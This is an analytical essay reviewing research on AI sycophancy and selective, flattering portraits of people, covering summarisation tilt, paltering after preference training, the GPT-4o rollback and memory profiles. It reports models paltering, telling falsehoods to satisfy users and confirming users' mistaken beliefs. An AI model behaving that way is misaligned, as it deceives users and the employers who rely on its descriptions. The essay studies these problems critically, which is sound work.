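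Chan, Li and Suen (2005), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, model a school that knows which of its students are good. Employers see how many As it gives, but not how many students deserve them. Suppose that 60% of the students are good in one year out of five, and 30% are good in the other, ordinary years. In an ordinary year, the school could still give As to 60% of its students. That would help the mediocre students who got them, but it would make an A worth less to the good students. In the model, a school that cares three times as much about the pay of a good student as about that of a mediocre one inflates its grades in one ordinary year out of four. When employers see 60% As, there is an even chance that 60% of the students are good, and a student with an A has a 75% chance of being good.

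Employers in this model are right on average, but good students are worse off than they would be under honest grading, and mediocre students are better off. The school also does worse overall than it would if it could commit to honest grades, but outsiders cannot check whether it has kept that commitment. Once employers trust its As, it is tempted to give a few extra. A manager who writes references for several engineers is in a similar position, because overpraising one makes employers trust praise for the next one less.

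Grade inflation can also spread between schools. Chan and colleagues find that when the quality of students at two schools is related, inflation at one makes it easier for the other to inflate, so a single change at one school can lead to a series of increases at both. Inflation gets worse if some employers take grades at face value, and Swift and colleagues' experiments suggest that many do. Printing the class average on transcripts does not solve the problem, because employers in the model already know how many As the school gives. Fixing the share of As can help in some cases because outsiders can easily check it, but it is unfair to good students in unusually strong years.

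Information can disappear even if nobody gets an undeserved grade. *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2010) studies schools that can make transcripts vaguer but cannot mislead employers about their students' average ability. The paper quotes Robert Gordon, who placed economics graduates for Northwestern University. When recruiters asked for his three best graduates, he insisted on giving them the names of his best six.

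A school can gain from this kind of vagueness when weak students are plentiful. In one of Ostrovsky and Schwarz's examples, abilities at half of the schools are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and abilities at the other half from 0 to 50. There is one job per student, and job desirability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. With complete transcripts, students at a stronger school get jobs with an average desirability of 62.5. If one of these schools withholds all grades, employers assume each of its students has the school's average ability, 50. A student of that ability gets a job with a desirability of 75, because so many students are weaker. All the stronger schools therefore have a reason to hide information. In equilibrium, no student appears to have an ability above 75, even if the student's true ability is 100.

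Since the number of good jobs is fixed, hiding information only changes who gets them. That wastes talent if able people produce more in better jobs. In the example, hiding information loses about 14% of what perfect matching would have gained over random matching. If the most desirable jobs benefited less from ability than other jobs did, hiding information could make the matching more efficient. Readers can recover some of the hidden information if they know the conventions behind the praise, as with the graded phrases in German references.

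### When one model writes for many candidates

None of these models includes an AI system that writes for many candidates at once. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that a single school with all the students would not care how much it disclosed, because every better placement for one student would mean a worse one for another. This suggests that an AI system that wrote for every applicant, and gave their interests equal weight, would also gain nothing from flattery.

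But chatbots usually answer one request at a time. When Lind asks for a portrait of her strengths, she does not mention the other applicants, so the system acts as her advocate and then as each rival's. It may flatter more freely than a school would. In Chan and colleagues' model, the school holds back because undeserved As hurt its own good students. A system that handles each request separately has no such reason for restraint. Its developer could provide one by setting a policy for all portraits, which would be easier than getting thousands of separate referees to agree on a policy.

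If one system wrote most portraits, readers might learn its habits faster than they would learn the habits of many referees. That would help trusting readers become sceptical, but they still could not tell which of the engineers with four compliments had no faults in their files.

Readers would also lose the benefit of independent opinions. If three referees each picked four of Lind's 20 facts at random, there would be a 49% chance that at least one mentioned the boiler. If all three used the same system and it gave them the same four facts, the chance would be 20% if the system picked those facts at random and zero if it picked them to flatter. The employer might take the agreement between the letters as confirmation. Human referees do not pick facts at random, but they often know different things about a candidate, and some are blunter than others.

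### Facts chosen to fit what the user already believes

An AI system may also choose facts that fit its user's opinion, whether or not they flatter the subject. If Lind's manager says she is careless, it might mention the boiler and the late reports, but if he says she is careful, it might mention her licence and her trainees' exam results. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model what this does to a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the evidence is unbiased. A user can make this mistake, as the trusting reader does, without wanting to be right or to hear praise.

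Suppose that many managers think an engineer is equally likely to be careful or careless. They expect 80% of the facts about a careful engineer to be favourable, compared with 40% for a careless one. Half tell the system their guess is "careful", and half say "careless". The system then shows each manager one fact, chosen as if that manager's guess were true. A favourable fact raises a manager's confidence that she is careful from 50% to 67%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 25%. On average, those who guessed "careful" end up at 58% and those who guessed "careless" at 42%.

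The average across all the managers is still 50%, so as a group they have learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The system in effect draws its evidence from the users' own beliefs, so the evidence cannot move those beliefs on average. But each manager who keeps getting facts that fit his guess will become more certain of it. If the engineer is careful, unbiased facts would have gradually convinced both groups of this.

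Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with number puzzles. They asked 557 online participants to find the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers told some versions to pick examples that fitted the participant's guess (such as 8-10-12) or contradicted it (such as 2-8-14). Another version used a list of random even numbers, and the default version had no instructions about how to choose.

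| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent, 11.8% of participants found the rule. Users of the default chatbot found it about as rarely as users of the one told to confirm their guesses. They grew more confident even though only about one in 17 had found the rule. People who saw random examples lost confidence, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong answer.

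The differences in confidence are clearer than some of the differences in discovery. The gap in discovery between examples that fitted the guess and those that contradicted it could easily be due to chance, but the gap between random examples and the default chatbot probably isn't. More people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating in the random group than in the group that saw confirming examples (16.1% against 1.8%), which may have affected that comparison.

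The puzzle resembles an accurate but selective portrait because its examples can fit the true rule and still mislead. But the puzzle was abstract and had low stakes. People have stronger opinions about colleagues and themselves than about number sequences, which could make them harder to mislead or more eager for confirmation. A manager can also check a portrait against what he has seen at work.

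A manager may not check the portraits that most need checking. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) is a theoretical paper about users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. When users check this way, a model's best answers lean towards what the user already believes. The theory concerns estimates rather than descriptions of people, but managers may well treat portraits the same way. A manager who already thought Lind careless would have little reason to check a portrait that opened with the boiler, even if it left out her licence and the three engineers she trained.

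## Do language models tilt their summaries, and why?

Language models often change the balance of a text when they summarise or edit it, but the change is not always flattering. In some experiments they played down praise. Most of the experiments cover news, product reviews, company filings and essays, and only a few cover descriptions of people.

The closest evidence comes from *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examined openly available models' summaries of interviews about people's lives. The models tended to frame events more positively than the person had experienced them, and they did not give emotionally weighty events the right emphasis. They altered men's emotional expression more than women's, and larger models did not reliably do better. If a man described losing his business as the worst year of his life, such a summary might call it a turning point. The study is direct evidence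 that models tilt descriptions of people favourably, but the summaries covered life stories rather than records of performance, and no employer was going to act on them.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) measured the tone of résumé summaries and found that it hardly changed with the candidate's name. Changing the race or gender that the name suggested moved average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some models wrote more positively than others, with GPT-4o-mini above Google's Gemma, so how favourably an applicant is described may depend partly on which tool the employer bought. The comparison doesn't show which model was more accurate. Résumés are already favourable, so a faithful summary would sound positive too.

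### Interviews, product reviews and news

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's for 22–26% of the interviews and 15–35% of the reviews, depending on the model. Adding up their figures for each direction of change gives the following shares of all summaries.

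| Model | Interviews: more favourable | Interviews: less favourable | Reviews: more favourable | Reviews: less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The summaries were more favourable than the interviews somewhat more often than they were less favourable, mostly because some negative interviews got neutral summaries. With product reviews, however, three models made the sentiment more favourable about as often as less favourable, and Phi-3-mini made it less favourable more than twice as often as more favourable. The most common change was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down positive sentiment in reviews.

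That conclusion may be too strong. Online reviews are usually favourable, so there is more praise to lose than criticism. A labelling model will also misjudge some borderline texts in either direction. The results would also fit a general tendency to make summaries more neutral, which would make an engineer with a terrible record look better and one with an excellent record look worse. Newer models have since replaced all four, three of which were small even when they came out.

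The same experiment also found a tilt unrelated to tone, with between 4% and 8% of the summaries markedly closer in content to the beginning of the source than to the middle. Mara Lind's file lists her 14 favourable facts first, so a model that relied more on the beginning would flatter her even if it had no preference for good news. The same tendency would hurt her if the firm had put the warning on page one.

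News summaries by AI systems can be compared with ones by professional writers. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) used 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, whether by selective emphasis, omission or loaded wording. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the researchers used expert labels for 320 of the summaries to correct for the models' errors.

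Larger models, such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, often framed the news more than the human writers did. The human-written summaries framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories, and many of the larger models exceeded both figures. But framing can be unfavourable, and the benchmark does not show which way the models leaned. In one example, the human summary reported that people in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

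Larger versions within a model family framed slightly less than smaller ones, so size alone does not explain the difference. Training on the human-written summaries seems to matter more. Models trained on them had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower on average. A developer who wanted fairer portraits could try training a model on fair examples, if enough existed.

### What a long file loses in a short summary

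When the models in *JANUS* summarised six short facts, they left out almost none of them. Models leave out more when they compress more heavily. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had models cut 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook was bad, neutral or good.

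When models read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead of the full filing, their verdict changed in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, because their verdict also changed in 7.0% of cases when they reread the full filing. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%. Because the readers were models, the experiment does not measure how often a human investor would change their mind.

The summaries kept the headline results but dropped much of the context readers needed to interpret them. This context, which included caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues took summaries that had changed the verdict and put the missing context back. That restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate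 facts. So missing context explains part of the problem, but most of the verdicts did not change back when it was restored.

This is probably the most useful result for thinking about Lind, although it concerns companies. "Shortest average repair time in her team" is a headline, and "29th of 40 in the firm" is the kind of context that these summaries dropped. Omitting it flatters her, but a similar omission could just as easily harm someone whose headline was a warning and whose context was a faulty alarm that had gone off all week. Lee and colleagues also found no common direction, since some models' summaries made verdicts more pessimistic and others made them more optimistic.

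### Edited essays and peer reviews

Even when a person has already written the text, a model can make it more emotional, with a lean towards the positive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each. They asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the essays, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models increased the use of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%, while the students typically changed either by less than 5%.

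Word counts don't capture all of the changes. One student had listed four benefits of self-driving cars and four drawbacks before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5-mini's version kept all four benefits but reduced the drawbacks to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. It also kept the conclusion, but a reader would learn much less about the case against. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from it how common such edits are.

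They also ran an experiment in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini were neutral 69% more often than essays by people who had no AI. A model can evidently use more positive words and still make an opinion more neutral.

Peer review resembles a job reference more closely than any of these tasks. A reviewer assesses somebody's work, and a conference committee that may know it less well acts on the assessment. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, each of which had one review by a human and one that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. (The paper's abstract puts the gap at a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.)

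The gap was far larger when models reviewed papers on their own. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers from the same conference, in the form the human reviewers had seen.

| Reviewer | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
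| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 | 8.00 | 8.03 |

GPT-5's scores were too high, but they were still somewhat higher for better papers. Llama 4 gave almost every paper an 8, so its scores were no help in choosing between them. The gap was smaller at the actual conference, plausibly because the people who submitted AI-generated reviews picked or adjusted the scores themselves.

These models reported the faults they found. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer typically covered 27% of those that colleagues had raised. Much of that difference comes from length, since GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 words per review and humans about 450. But a review can list many faults and still give a glowing score, so testing portraits only for omissions can miss flattery. For example, a reference could describe the boiler incident in full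 and still recommend Lind without reservation for the boiler room.

### Are language models positive in general?

Several researchers have written about a "positivity bias". *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, describes it as a tendency for model-written text to have a more positive tone than human writing. The edited essays mostly fit that description. But the tone is more positive only on average, and not every summary is more favourable than its source. The product reviews and financial filings are clear exceptions.

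The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that models are too generous when they retell someone's life or grade someone's work. The peer reviews support it with large numbers, and the life stories support it for descriptions of people. Neither involved a job reference or a chatbot's profile of its user. Models differ too much for a general rule to show whether a particular product flatters people, so anyone who wants to know will have to compare its descriptions with the files they are based on.

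### How liking becomes a training signal

Preference training is an obvious explanation for such generosity, although developers do not reward a model only for being liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight developers give each signal shapes the resulting model.

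Suppose developers use only two signals to train a model that writes portraits: a score for how much people like each portrait and a penalty for false statements.

| Portrait of Lind | Liking | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits her with leading the firm's safety programme, which is false | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Gives the four favourable facts | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives two favourable facts, the warning and the late reports | 5 | 0 | 5 |

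Training favours the four-fact portrait. If the developers double the penalty for falsehood, the false portrait's score falls to −3, but the four-fact portrait still beats the balanced one by three points. No penalty for falsehood can close that gap, because both portraits are true. The developers would have to reward the inclusion of material facts, or find raters who care whether those facts are included.

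Such raters may be hard to find. Lind knows about the boiler and would probably rather not read about it. A paid rater who sees only the finished text cannot tell that anything is missing. The plant manager would mind the omission a great deal, but he isn't using the chatbot, so nobody asks him to rate the text.

Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model at first writes the flattering and the balanced portrait equally often, and 70% of raters prefer the flattering one, which is odds of 7 to 3. In the standard mathematical account of preference training, the trained model's odds are its original odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to some power. The power is higher when developers let training move the model further from its starting point. With a power of 4, the odds become about 30 to 1, and the model writes the flattering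 portrait 97% of the time.

This is an inference from how the training works. Training can reward a model for selecting favourable facts even under a strict rule against falsehood, but that does not prove it has done so in any product that writes portraits.

### Paltering before and after preference training

The most relevant experiment is about shopping. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth, and counts paltering as one form of it. In the main test, an AI assistant could see a table of product features while the user could see only the price, much as a reference writer can see a file that an employer can't. The researchers tested each of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after preference training aimed at user satisfaction.

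The trained models pleased people more, earning a perfect rating for over 80% of their responses, but they also paltered more. Liang and colleagues report that paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test, but only by 7.9% across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and 4.1% on political questions. Paltering also became more harmful. On the study's measure of how well users' purchases turned out, it lowered scores by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, when making claims without evidence lowered them by 0.53.

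However, the trained models also told far more outright falsehoods. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, Llama 3 claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. Training for satisfaction had rewarded good news, whether true or not. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training on what people like can teach a model to mislead. It does not test whether a model that has learned to avoid falsehoods would switch to selecting flattering facts.

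The paltering figures also depend on a model judge, and paltering is hard to label even for people. Human labellers in the study agreed only slightly more often than chance. The judge matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where the humans strongly agreed. The increase in the shopping test is large enough that it is probably real, but the smaller increases are less certain.

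### The GPT-4o update and the hidden profiles

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed how users' approval can distort a product that millions of people use. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model did well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The episode concerned flattery and validation in conversation, so its relevance to portraits is again an inference.

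Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive who led AI work on the Bing search engine, has given an account in which portraits themselves play a part. When his team first released a memory feature, it planned to let users see and edit the profiles that the AI had written of them. People were furious at remarks such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. Parakhin had argued against this until colleagues showed him his own profile, which upset him badly. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, he draws a direct line from such reactions to flattering models: "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF." (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.)

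This is only Parakhin's testimony, and it is unclear which company's training he knew about. The Decoder presents his remarks as being about ChatGPT, but the blogger Simon Willison (2025) labels them as being about Bing. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* notes that Parakhin worked closely with OpenAI but that it is unclear how far he speaks for it. OpenAI's two statements on the update do not mention angry reactions to profiles. Parakhin may well have seen the reactions firsthand and only guessed at their effect on GPT-4o.

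The Decoder's headline also depends on the profiles being true. A chatbot that infers narcissism from someone's search questions could easily be wrong, and people have good reason to object to a bad diagnosis. Even by Parakhin's account, the immediate response was to hide the profiles, so the system could have gone on using a harsh profile while flattering the person it described.

### Informing and pleasing

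Preference training may also get too much of the blame. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy scores were nearly as high before preference training as after it. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' result, because they trained their models to satisfy users, while Yang and colleagues' models went through ordinary training. Training a model to satisfy users can make it much worse, but a model can pick up most of its sycophancy before preference training.

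Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, also found that the starting model mattered a great deal. They used short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion of a cake, a poem or a presentation. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases. To interpret the choices, the researchers used a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

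total value = *a* × informativeness + *b* × kindness + *c* × self-presentation

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will work out the true rating. Kindness is the rating the listener would expect after hearing the phrase, since people like to think their cake deserved five stars. Self-presentation measures how well the phrase conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose a phrase with a higher total value. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from each model's choices.

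People who try to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to say something like "not amazing", which is true but would also describe a much better cake. A reference writer who calls Lind's safety record "not perfect" does the same.

Telling the language models to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted their weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's. A manager who asks for "something nice" about Lind may therefore get a bigger tilt from a model than from a human assistant. This is an inference, because the models were choosing a phrase, not selecting facts from a file. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two open models with two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, but the choice of starting model seemed to affect the final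 weights more than the feedback or the method did.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably help. In the scenes about cakes and poems, models that reasoned first put more weight on informing than on pleasing. In Liang and colleagues' advice scenarios, reasoning first led to more paltering. The results may differ because reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal the situation suggests, and many of the advice scenarios involved recommending a product. Paltering also increased when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's. An AI system writing a reference for Lind has a similar conflict, since it is working for her or her manager while an employer relies on the reference. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced.

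### Warmth and stored context

Training a model to sound friendly can make it less reliable, even when the training doesn't use ratings from users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, to imitate the warmer replies. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than those of the originals.

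Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Training a chatbot to sound friendly might therefore make its yearly recaps less candid, but the experiment did not test descriptions of people. It measured wrong answers to factual questions, whereas a recap can be accurate and still leave out unflattering facts.

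A system's memory of its user can matter too. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models personal dilemmas, with and without what the chatbot had learned about each student. A model judge checked whether each response told the user they had done anything wrong.

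Adding a short memory profile of the student made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini 16%. Llama 4 Scout was affected by the full conversations instead, which made it 25% more agreeable. Even invented conversations unrelated to the student made it 15% more agreeable. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or real conversations, so the effect is avoidable. With GPT-4o, memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

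These results concern advice. In portraits, memory could either reduce or increase the tilt. If Lind has told a chatbot about the boiler, it can draw on a material fact it would otherwise lack when she asks it to describe her, but it may also have learned that she would rather not hear about the boiler again.

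## What do AI systems tell people about themselves?

When Mara Lind asks a chatbot to describe her, it can draw only on what she has told it, not on an employee file. She may have asked about pump seals, complained about her manager and requested help with a late inspection report. So the fair benchmark is the opinion a sensible reader would form from her conversations. If she never mentioned the boiler, leaving it out is not a fault in the description.

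Chat systems turn conversations into a profile by storing some facts, drawing conclusions from them, and condensing the result. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing from inferring with the example of a user who wants help writing an email to request sick leave. The system could store that she asked her manager for leave. It could also infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she stated. When she later asks what the system knows about her, it has to condense all this into a few paragraphs. The system can leave out unfavourable material at any of these steps.

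### What ChatGPT remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under the EU's data protection law and donated it. It reports 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request such as "remember this".

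Of the memories, 52% contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire, which includes preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded an emotion. This fits OpenAI's stated policy of keeping details that will stay useful, but it could also skew how a user is described. One memory was "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." If Lind asked how to stop filing reports late, a similar memory might record that she wants to manage her time better, which would be true but much more flattering than "files inspection reports late".

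This is only a possible route to flattery, because the study did not measure whether the memories were favourable. Some clearly were not, such as ChatGPT's records that users felt lonely, feared failure or relied heavily on its advice. A system with such notes could write a candid portrait, so if its portraits are flattering, it probably selects the favourable details when it writes them.

Most of the memories were faithful to the conversations. Dash and colleagues describe 84% as directly grounded in what users wrote, but this figure comes from counting how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, and a memory can reuse a user's words and still get the user wrong. GPT-4o's judgments are more informative. It classed 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user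 asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

These figures could be too high or too low. GPT-4o did not have access to files users had uploaded, so some memories it rejected may have been correct. But the history it checked against included earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could have counted as support for another.

People seem fairly relaxed about seeing what an AI system can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from users' own ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to judge 215 of these inferences. The users were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences seemed wrong or distorted, while others were correct but the user wanted them hidden. Their reactions were much milder than the fury Parakhin described when users saw their profiles.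 However, these 18 people had agreed to inspect such inferences, so they may be unusually tolerant.

### Details the user never supplied

A system can have accurate notes and still invent things when it writes from them. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 language models by giving them three facts about each of 150 fictional people. One person was a software engineer who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over the coffee. The models carried out six tasks for each person, and a model judge sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into restatements of the facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and inventions.

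On average, 42% of a model's claims were stereotypes or inventions, with models ranging from 35% to 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best and the small model Qwen3-8B did worst, but the results depended more on the task than on the model.

| What the user asked for | Claims that restated the facts | Stereotypes and inventions |
|---|---|---|
| A description of their home | 15.0% | 57.8% |
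| A letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 48.2% |
| Their main source of stress | 22.0% | 39.8% |
| A weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 38.7% |
| A dating profile | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| A birthday gift | 40.0% | 27.0% |

The figures are high partly because of what the models were asked to do. Asking a chatbot to describe a home it knows nothing about invites a guess, and the judge counted unsupported details even when the task required them. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the answers incorrect, so the models could evidently keep to the evidence when asked to. A human who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time about which ones went beyond the evidence, so errors by the judge probably don't explain the high figures.

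This also helps explain why ChatGPT's memories look so much better supported. A memory records something from a conversation, but a dating profile has to fill a page. Also, real users have usually told their chatbot more than three facts.

Unsupported details can pile up if a system saves its own guesses. In a pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred details after eight rounds of conversation. One was an "urban professional lifestyle", which it kept even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the pilot shows what can happen under that policy rather than how any product works.

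Sun and colleagues did not test whether the unsupported claims flattered people. Lind would notice an invented flat immediately, but she would find it much harder to reject "you stay calm under pressure", because she could probably think of a day when she did.

### Archetypes, awards and the Barnum effect

"Your Year with ChatGPT", which OpenAI introduced in December 2025, gave users an archetype and awards based on their year of conversations. This format leaves little room for unfavourable facts. If Lind had spent the autumn asking for help with overdue reports, a recap might name her "Deadline Rescuer" (an invented award), but it wouldn't give her an award for filing late. An award can also seem to recognise skill when it doesn't. If it marks whatever a user did most, every user qualifies for one, however badly they did it.

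Like the programme for the engineers' dinner, such a recap is hardly deceptive, because few people expect criticism in something written to celebrate them. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will produce a 2026 edition, but users can prompt ChatGPT for their own recap and ask it to list their faults too.

Archetypes are well suited to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague and mostly favourable descriptions as accurate and personal. If a chatbot told Lind, "You set high standards for yourself, though you sometimes doubt whether you meet them," she might think of the maintenance manual she wrote and the week after her formal warning, and feel that the chatbot had understood her. But she would have supplied those details herself, and her colleagues could match the same sentence to details from their own lives.

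A vague compliment can be true of almost everyone and still make each reader feel special, so Lind's agreement that the sentence fits her is weak evidence about her. Suppose 20% of engineers have unusually high standards. If 95% of those engineers and 90% of the rest would say the sentence fits them, Lind's agreement raises the chance that she has unusually high standards from 20% to only 21%.

Unlike a horoscope, a chatbot can also put such compliments next to real details from its memory. If a recap correctly mentions Lind's pumps and her vibration course, she may trust its remarks about her character more. This is an inference about how the effect might work in AI portraits. Researchers could easily test it by swapping the vague sentences between users and seeing whether anyone noticed.

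Some evidence suggests that people find AI statements about themselves more convincing when they are favourable. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people answered questions about astrology and personality and played an investment game. Each then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and a personality assessment. Half received positive predictions and half negative ones.

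People who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale than people who received positive ones did. The estimated rating for a typical positive AI prediction was 5.10. Nothing the participants had done supported either version, so the difference suggests that people judged the predictions partly by whether they liked them. The gap was similar for all three supposed sources, so it reflects how people judge predictions rather than anything specific to AI. Participants did rate the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, so the "AI" label made predictions somewhat more credible.

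The participants judged forecasts, not descriptions of their character or record. People also know more about their past than their future, so they could be harder to fool with a description of themselves. Still, a developer who asked users whether their recap was accurate would get better ratings for a kinder one, even if it was no more accurate.

### How flattery affects people's view of themselves

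Flattering chatbots can raise people's opinion of themselves. The experiments that found this tested conversation and advice, so they apply to portraits only indirectly.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, in which people discussed divisive political topics with a chatbot. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, which had 1,083 participants. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, some with a version that affirmed their views and some with one that challenged them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other topics and models.

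People who talked to flattering chatbots became more certain of their political views and held more extreme ones. They also became more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics and not about the participants. A description that directly praised someone's intelligence might have a larger effect, or people might be more wary of it.

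The third experiment is especially relevant to selective emphasis because it separated facts from praise. Some chatbots offered facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts mainly drove the changes in political views, while the validation mainly drove people's enjoyment. If portraits work the same way, Lind would enjoy "what an impressive year", but a list of her four best achievements would do more to change her mind. Deleting the compliments from a portrait would then make it less pleasant but not much less misleading.

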